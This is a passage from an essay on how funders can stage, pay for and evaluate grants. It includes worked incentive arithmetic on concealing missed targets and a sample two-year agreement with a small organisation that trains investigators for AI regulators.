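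Other kinds of work can follow the same stages with different evidence. A policy group might start with scored targets and, after its first legislative session, let an evaluator interview officials. A research group might first show that a method works on problems with known answers, then pay for outside reviews and a replication.

Funders should let organisations report results that nobody planned. One of GiveWell's early grants helped Tanzania's government supply more amoxicillin, an antibiotic, to its clinics. Nobody had expected the grant to help with forecasting demand for bed nets and HIV drugs, but officials later said this was one of its main benefits. Such results should go in a separate section of the organisation's report, so that they don't replace targets it missed.

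### Payments, bad news and the cost of evaluation

Paying in instalments limits what a funder can lose, but it can leave staff wondering every few months whether they still have jobs. Funders can reduce this uncertainty by attaching conditions to as few payments as possible and deciding whether each condition has been met well before the money runs out. Most payments should depend on the organisation carrying out its tests and reporting them honestly. A bad result should stop a payment only if it makes the next stage pointless, such as finding that regulators have no vacancies.

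Funders say they want to hear about failures, but founders will watch what happens to people who report them. Suppose a founder who hides a missed target has a 25% chance of being found out and losing the grant, and an 80% chance of renewal if she isn't found out. Her overall chance of renewal is then 60% (0.75 × 0.8). If the funder renews only 40% of the grants whose holders admit to a miss, it is rewarding concealment. The funder can reduce this incentive by treating honest reports more generously, or by using an outside reviewer who makes discovery more likely. If the chance of discovery rises to 60%, hiding the miss gives her only a 32% chance of renewal, less than the 40% for admitting it. GiveWell has learned to distrust partners who report no problems.

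The funder should pay for any evidence it requires beyond what the organisation needs to run its work. Otherwise the money comes out of teaching or research, and small organisations pay proportionally more, because calling ten regulators costs the same whether a course has 20 students or 200. Someone other than the founder should also commission any outside study, so that the evaluator doesn't depend on the founder for the next contract.

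Several funders together can ask for more evidence than a small team can provide. Lewars thinks a set of targets should take about half a day to complete each year. Someone who had done this work inside an organisation replied that it usually takes longer, and becomes extremely time-consuming when each funder negotiates its own list. If four funders each choose five indicators, and each indicator takes six hours a year, the organisation spends 120 hours a year on them, compared with 30 for a shared list of five. Lewars agrees that funders should share, and thinks a funder can persuade another funder more easily than a grantee can. The largest funder could negotiate the list, and the others could accept it or pay for whatever they add.

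### A one-page agreement

The six-person organisation now applies for $1.8 million for the next two years. It has taught two classes and wants to teach a third. It might sign the following agreement with its main funder on 1 September.

| Subject | What the two sides agree |
|---|---|
| Question | Do regulators gain investigators they would otherwise have lacked? |
| Month 3 | Four of ten regulators agree in writing to interview graduates for a funded vacancy (60% likely). If fewer do, the organisation recruits no third class and proposes another plan or closes |
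| Month 11 | Twelve of 20 students satisfy two regulators' investigators in a staged incident with a third of the records missing (65%). If fewer do, the course does not grow |
| Month 18 | Regulators have hired four of the third class to investigate incidents (50%). If not, the organisation explains why before asking for renewal |
| Month 23 | Eighteen months after admission, the share working for regulators is at least 15 points higher among the second and third classes than among near-miss applicants (40%) |
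| Payments | $450,000 on signing, $900,000 after month 6 and $450,000 after month 18 |
| Conditions | Only the month 3 test can stop a payment. Otherwise the funder pays once it has the results, good or bad |
| Bad news | The organisation reports a missed target within two weeks, and every target stays in the yearly report |
| Changes | Either side can propose a new target, but the old one stays on the page with the reason for the change |
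| Evaluation | The funder adds $40,000: $25,000 for investigators to mark the exercise, $10,000 for an outside reviewer and $5,000 for looking up careers |
| Other funders | They receive the same report, and pay for any extra indicator |
| Renewal | The funder decides by month 20 and gives its reasons in writing |
| Publication | Both sides publish the targets and results, without names, by month 24 |

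Each probability assumes that the organisation has met the earlier targets. The test in month 3 protects the funder most. If the organisation fails it, the organisation still has three months of money to help its graduates and draw up a new plan, and the funder has spent $450,000 instead of $1.8 million. With a 40% chance of failure, this clause saves the funder $540,000 on average, less whatever the funder then spends on the new plan.

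The comparison in month 23 comes too late for the renewal decision, because staff would have only a month's notice if the funder declined. The funder can still use it to decide whether the course should expand. About 40 people in each group would be too few to study most outcomes, but it may be enough here because engineers rarely join AI regulators. If 5% of the near misses and 20% of the participants do so, the margin of error on the 15-point gap is about 14 points, so the organisation could barely distinguish the gap from no difference.

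The page doesn't cover catastrophic risk, so the funder has to decide whether better investigators at regulators would make a catastrophe less likely, and should record its reasons before signing. It could then ask the outside reviewer to collect accounts of the incidents that graduates handle, and invite two people who disagree about AI risk to read them once a year.

### Countable work and untested trust

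A funder that demands proof too early or too rigidly will push organisations towards work they can count. Suppose a six-person organisation could spend next year placing graduates in ordinary compliance jobs, with a 90% chance of success, or helping to pass a law on access to AI companies' records, with a 15% chance. Success would be worth one unit of good for the placements and 20 for the law, so working on the law would be worth three units on average and the placements 0.9. But if the founder's grant depended on hitting her target, she would choose the placements, because she has five colleagues to pay.

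The funder can prevent this by judging the quality of the plan and the honesty of the forecast as well as the result. It might also agree a mixture of safe and ambitious targets, so that one defeat in a legislature doesn't close the organisation. Demands for proof can also exclude new founders, since only organisations that already have money can afford a study.

When funders rely on trust, failures are harder to notice. *What I didn’t expect about being a funder* observes that a nonprofit with little social impact can keep going as long as it can tell donors a compelling story. Suppose that 30% of new organisations do useful work, and that a grantmaker's impression of an organisation is right 70% of the time. Half of the organisations she likes will do useful work. If she renews their grants two years later because she still likes the founders, the share is still half, because she has learned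 nothing new. If she also used an independent check that was right 70% of the time, the share would rise to 70% among the organisations that passed.

Long silences also damage trust. A founder and a funder often disagree, without realising it, about which expenses or changes of plan need explaining. If the funder doesn't look for two years, the small decisions made in that time can seem like a pattern of carelessness, and the founder, who thought the funder trusted her judgement, feels ambushed. A half-hour call every three months to go through the decision log together would reveal most of these differences while they were still small.
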